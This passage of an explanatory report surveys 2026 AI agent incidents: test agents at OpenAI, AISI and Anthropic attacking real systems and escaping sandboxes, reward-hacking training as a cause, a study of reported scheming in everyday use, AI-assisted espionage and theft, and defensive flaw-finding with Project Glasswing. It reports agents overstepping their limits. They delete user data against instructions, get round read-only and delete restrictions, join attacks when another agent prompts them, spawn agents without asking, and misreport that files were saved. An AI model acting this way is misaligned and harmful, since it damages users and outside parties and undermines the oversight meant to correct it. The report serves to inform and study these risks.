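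AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, so a false statement about the connection can't explain what happened in its case. AISI accepts part of the blame because it hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by legitimate means. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI still can't tell whether, or when, the agents recognised that their actions were real.

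OpenAI's agents behaved differently even in the same situation, where all of them had the opportunity to join the attack on Hugging Face. Some read about the attack and refused to join it, and one described it in its reasoning as "clearly unethical". Another hesitated because it had no authorisation, then went ahead when a different agent posted a message telling it to go.

It did put pressure on the agents, though. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI had also allowed some agents far more computation than its products allow, and the agents rarely gave up.

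Training probably contributed as well. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication increased during a training run that contributed to its research model. Anthropic tested the connection by training a model on 80 flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems, while the model it started from misbehaved less. Bad conduct can therefore itself result from a faulty training set-up, created months earlier in a different part of the company.

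The two explanations are compatible, because an incident needs both an opportunity and a model that takes it:

P(attack on a real system) = P(access) × P(attack | access)

Better isolation reduces the first factor, and better training reduces the second. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. That is a large improvement, but a company that runs thousands of tests can't rely on a model that does this about 30% of the time. Anthropic cautions that models may behave differently in a simulation than on the real internet.

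Outside critics disagree about which factor deserves more attention. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, blames OpenAI's engineering. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that she considers sandboxes notoriously insecure and says an environment linked to a software service was never truly sealed. Nuclear plants, by contrast, often physically disconnect critical systems. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network also favours stronger containment, but thinks people should prepare for models that even the best practices can't contain. The September escape supports both views, because OpenAI had left another gap and a model found it within weeks of a major effort to close such gaps.

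Others suspected publicity. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, told Straight Arrow that OpenAI's announcement was a PR exercise first and an apology second. OpenAI may well have benefited from the attention, but Hugging Face had reported the break-in before anyone connected it with OpenAI, so the event itself isn't in doubt. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained of the opposite error, that few people seemed ready to accept what the attack implied. (Its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.)

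Outsiders can't yet tell how much the instructions contributed at OpenAI, because its August report left out the prompt it had given the agents. Booth notes that California and New York require AI companies to report only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The known cases are therefore mostly those that companies chose to publish. In an initial scan of its own evaluations, METR (2026) found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

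### What this means for ordinary chat products

A chatbot without tools couldn't have done any of this. The incidents are more relevant to products that give a model a command line and internet access. Even these products differ from the tests, because their users rarely ask for a cyberattack, their sessions are usually much shorter than the 10 to 34 hours of Anthropic's runs, and their safeguards are on.

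Those safeguards seem to make a large difference. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran in the normal ChatGPT harness with its system prompt. When Anthropic tested its public safeguards on records of its three main incidents, it found that the hacking filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three and Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. The companies ran these tests themselves, after they knew what to look for, so the safeguards may work less well against something new.

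Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has asked Claude to attack anything, and AISI has seen no clear sign of it outside testing. That is reassuring about public products, but the agent that escaped in September was searching for information, not carrying out a hacking task. Booth also describes two cases from the companies' internal use of their models, which falls between testing and public release. OpenAI shut down one internal model after it got out of its sandbox. Anthropic learned that a Mythos model had gained unauthorised access when the model emailed a researcher who was having lunch in a park.

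A company's other models can also affect people who only use its chatbots. Kahn reports that OpenAI has acknowledged dozens more incidents since July, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia. In some incidents, agents leaked a total of 53 private images from ChatGPT users to the internet, which no setting in the users' own chat windows would have prevented.

### Whether any model copied its weights

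None of these accounts describes a model copying its own weights. Anthropic rules this out for its first three incidents, which took place on machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems. AISI found that no agent tried to break out of its sandbox or attack the institute's own systems.

OpenAI's case came closest to a model copying itself, since its agents gained administrator access to a research cluster and reached passwords for cloud services. OpenAI afterwards secured the research model's weights and tightened access to weights in general. That was a sensible precaution, but it isn't evidence that the agents had tried to take the weights. The agents were trying to raise a test score, which a second copy of the model wouldn't have improved.

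The agents put programs and data on outside computers, which they used as bases for their attack, but they did not copy a working model there. The model still ran on OpenAI's machines, so OpenAI could stop its agents by ending the test runs.

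## Agents in everyday use, in crime and in defence

Most people never ask an agent to attack anything, but an agent can still do a lot of damage with the access its user has given it. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collects 698 reported cases of AI systems misbehaving between October 2025 and March 2026. In one, a user asked Google's coding tool Antigravity to clear a cache, and it deleted everything on the D: drive, including years of photographs and client work, without asking for confirmation. In another, Claude Code deleted all the online systems behind a service, including a database with two and a half years of students' work. An agent running in OpenClaw, an open-source harness, deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop.

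Those agents had no barrier to get past, but some others reportedly got around restrictions. One user had blocked an agent from deleting files, but it found another way to delete them. OpenAI's Codex, running in read-only mode, noted the restriction in its written reasoning and then saved a file to disk anyway. These cases suggest that restricting one tool may leave an agent another way to reach the same files.

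Users can also lose data when an agent fails to act. Claude Opus 4.6 told a user that it had saved some files when their contents existed only in its context window. The user asked it twice to check, and it said the files were there. The harness then shortened the context, and the data was lost.

### How good the evidence from users is

Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organisation in London, searched X (formerly Twitter) for posts that mentioned AI alongside words for deception or shock. The posts also had to include a screenshot or a link to a conversation. Language models did nearly all the sorting.

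| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a cheap model flagged as possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents, without duplicates | 698 |

If Opus 4.6 wrongly passed just 0.2% of the 183,420 posts, about 367 of the 895 cases, or two-fifths, would be false. The researchers found good agreement between the model's scores and those of two human experts, but they compared only 52 posts, far too few to detect such a rare error.

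The title also overstates most of the cases. The researchers define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of users or developers, but they also counted behaviour that was only related to scheming. None of the 698 incidents scored 9, and 516 scored exactly 5, which means that the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or the report had credibility problems.

The only incident to score 8 is unusually well documented. An agent submitted code to matplotlib, a popular programming library, and when a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent published a blog post attacking him. The maintainer wrote his own account, and the agent's owner later published the agent's instructions, which didn't call for such a post.

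The researchers think ordinary error may explain the most harmful cases better than scheming does. These cases include a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business, where an internal coding agent called Kiro decided to delete and rebuild an environment. The distinction matters for prevention, though it makes little difference to someone who has lost a drive full of photographs. Backups and narrower permissions protect against both error and scheming, while training a model to be honest won't stop it from misunderstanding an instruction.

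The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while the number of flagged posts rose only 1.7-fold. Agents may have been behaving worse, or more people may have been using them, since several popular agents, including OpenClaw, came out during those months. Nobody knows how many sessions went well. If ten times as many people were using agents by March, the rate of incidents per user would have fallen by about half. The posts also come mainly from people who like technology and are free to share their work, so the collection probably misses most incidents inside companies. Although it is good evidence that agents do these things in ordinary use, it gives little indication of how often.

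### Espionage with Claude Code

Attackers have used agents against real targets. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

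The company estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. It searched networks, found and exploited flaws, tested stolen credentials and sorted the stolen data. People chose the targets, misled Claude about the purpose of the work and approved each major step. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack.

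Existing software did much of the technical work. The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source security testing tools, and the code it wrote mostly connected them to Claude. Skilled hackers use many of the same tools, so this doesn't make Claude's part trivial. But the percentage compares Claude only with the human operators and leaves out the tools' contribution.

Claude also reported obtaining credentials that turned out not to work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check everything it reported, which slowed them down. Anthropic considers these mistakes an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

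The percentages call for caution. Anthropic doesn't explain how it measured them. It names no victims and publishes no technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other security teams could look for. It also argues that the speed of the requests, several per second at peak, proves that the AI was working autonomously. That speed rules out a person typing each request, but an ordinary program can send requests that fast, so it doesn't show how many of the decisions were Claude's. Anthropic also sells Claude to defenders, and it uses the report to urge them to adopt AI. Still, the account is unflattering to Anthropic, whose safeguards failed to prevent the break-ins, and later cases fit the same pattern.

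### Attacks in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It is easier to check because it lists technical traces for several groups. Microsoft had separately described one group's method of theft in July.

That group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It used AI at every stage, from researching its targets to organising hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from one government authority in North Africa.

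Anthropic also found criminals it suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. In about 34 hours, one of them collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 organisations, and AI agents did nearly all the work. Most of these criminals' intrusions began with stolen credentials. In such cases, the agent contributes more by quickly working out what a stolen password or key gives access to than by breaking in.

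Anthropic concludes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its best example is a single French-speaking activist who attacked political parties, media organisations and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, including people's political opinions. But other cases support a weaker conclusion, that AI probably added speed and scale to skills the attackers already had. The Russian operation matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, an established espionage group. A Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organisations included two undergraduates, but both were studying computing and one had interned at a security company.

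All the hacking in the report involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the stronger Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic says the cases are the most notable it found and aren't typical of misuse. Anthropic can also see only attackers who use Claude. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no record with any AI company, so these reports can't show how common such attacks are.

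Attackers now also steal access to AI. The activist worked for a month using only other people's API keys, the credentials that let a program use a model. The owner of a stolen key pays for the attacker's computing, and the attack looks like the owner's activity. Another group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never reached it.

### The Binance theft

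In late October 2026, thieves took more than $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. American authorities blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). Binance said the attack involved a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of its internal AI tools (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). According to EconoTimes, AI tools helped the attackers reach the devices of engineers who worked on the exchange's wallets, which hold its cryptocurrency (*Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign*, 2026).

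Calling this a $6.3 billion theft by AI would be misleading, because fake recruiters and tampered downloads are old tricks that don't require AI. Thieves who had already deceived staff and tampered with their software might have reached the same devices another way.

The case is better evidence of the risk of giving AI tools access to a company's systems. An internal assistant that can reach many of those systems is useful to staff, but an intruder who takes control of it gets the same access. The intruder doesn't need a powerful model of their own, because the company has already connected one. But the account comes from Binance, which has an interest in making the attack sound unusually clever.

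### Flaws found in widely used software

Defenders use the same abilities to find flaws before attackers do. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through its Project Glasswing programme. The company began adding about 150 more in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). This work produces unusually good evidence of these abilities, because the people who maintain the software can check whether each flaw is real.

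Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. In November, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported that OpenAI's specialised model had found another 81, and that Mozilla had begun distributing security updates. Either the earlier searches had missed these flaws or programmers had introduced them since.

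Such totals are a poor measure of how safe a browser is. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Firefox used to group some of the flaws it found internally into a single entry in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known flaws. It now publishes a separate notice for each one, so the number of notices can rise even if the number of flaws doesn't.

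Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. The table shows what had happened by May to the flaws the model rated as serious.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| The model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers as serious (estimate) | 530 |
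| Fixed | 75 |

About 91% of the flaws that people checked were real, a high rate for an automated search, but the model had overestimated the severity of about three in ten of those. The sharp drop towards the bottom of the table comes mostly from a shortage of people. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies fixing their own code moved much faster. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

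Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found "something fishy about the data" and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details. Anthropic gives a standard industry reason for secrecy, which is that publishing a flaw before people have installed the fix helps attackers. That reason was fair in May, when the usual 90-day waiting period had barely begun, but it becomes less convincing for flaws reported many months ago.

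### Why the counts disagree

By November, the published results still looked modest. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that tracks security flaws, examined Anthropic's public list. The list had grown to 37,966 findings, with only 217 marked as fixed. Over the previous two months, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and just 15 fixes. VulnCheck could attribute 442 entries in the CVE list to Anthropic and knew of only two that attackers had exploited.

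Yet in October, Anthropic had announced that at least 129,000 verified flaws were found through Glasswing between April and July. The figure came from a survey of some of the partners, and Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times greater, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

The figures differ so much mainly because they cover different software. Anthropic's public list began with the results of its open-source scan, whereas the survey covers partners, who mostly searched their own code. As Braun and Kerschbaumer point out, companies don't have to give CVE entries to flaws they find internally. A partner could therefore find and fix thousands of flaws without adding one to VulnCheck's count. But outsiders can't check the survey, and the partners may not all have used the same definition of a flaw.

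VulnCheck makes a good case that finding flaws has far outpaced fixing them, but some of its other arguments are weaker. It counts more than 1,650 duplicates against the project, but a flaw that others also found is probably real. The low number of exploited flaws also doesn't show that the flaws it found were harmless, because the project aims to fix flaws before anyone exploits them.

The most useful challenge to Anthropic's accuracy figures comes from the free program curl. Its developers had found that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe security flaws, had confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess nine. Most projects would probably get more accurate reports, because curl is already so heavily checked. But Anthropic now also offers maintainers a scanning service that leaves more of the checking to them, and a maintainer who receives unchecked reports from a model shouldn't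 expect nine in ten to be real.

Defenders also need models that will do work resembling an attack. In October, Anthropic expanded a programme that gives vetted security professionals versions of its models with fewer safeguards. In a test with 50 simulated attack tasks, the safeguards on the ordinary version of Claude Opus 5.5 blocked every task. The version for authorised attack testing blocked none and completed 34, the same number as the model completed with no safeguards. Because what a model will do depends partly on whose account is being used, a vetted security team's credentials are especially attractive to thieves.

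### Self-copying outside the laboratory

None of these cases is a confirmed example of a model copying itself, although Shaffer Shane and colleagues list two incidents under "self-replication". In one, Gemini was only supposed to make a plan, but reportedly started a second agent with permission to change files. In the other, an agent called JARVIS had too much work and set up a new agent, VISION, on a cloud server without asking its user. Neither report mentions copied weights, so in both cases an agent started another agent rather than copying itself.

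The attackers in Anthropic's reports had little reason to copy a model. With a stolen API key, they could use a better model than most of them could run themselves, at someone else's expense. But Anthropic could cut off their access.

However, these sources would probably miss a real case. Posts on X depend on a user noticing something odd, and Anthropic's records cover only Claude. If an open-weight model copied itself onto a neglected server, there might be no user to take a screenshot and no AI company with a record of it. The server's owner might notice only that a graphics processor was unusually busy.
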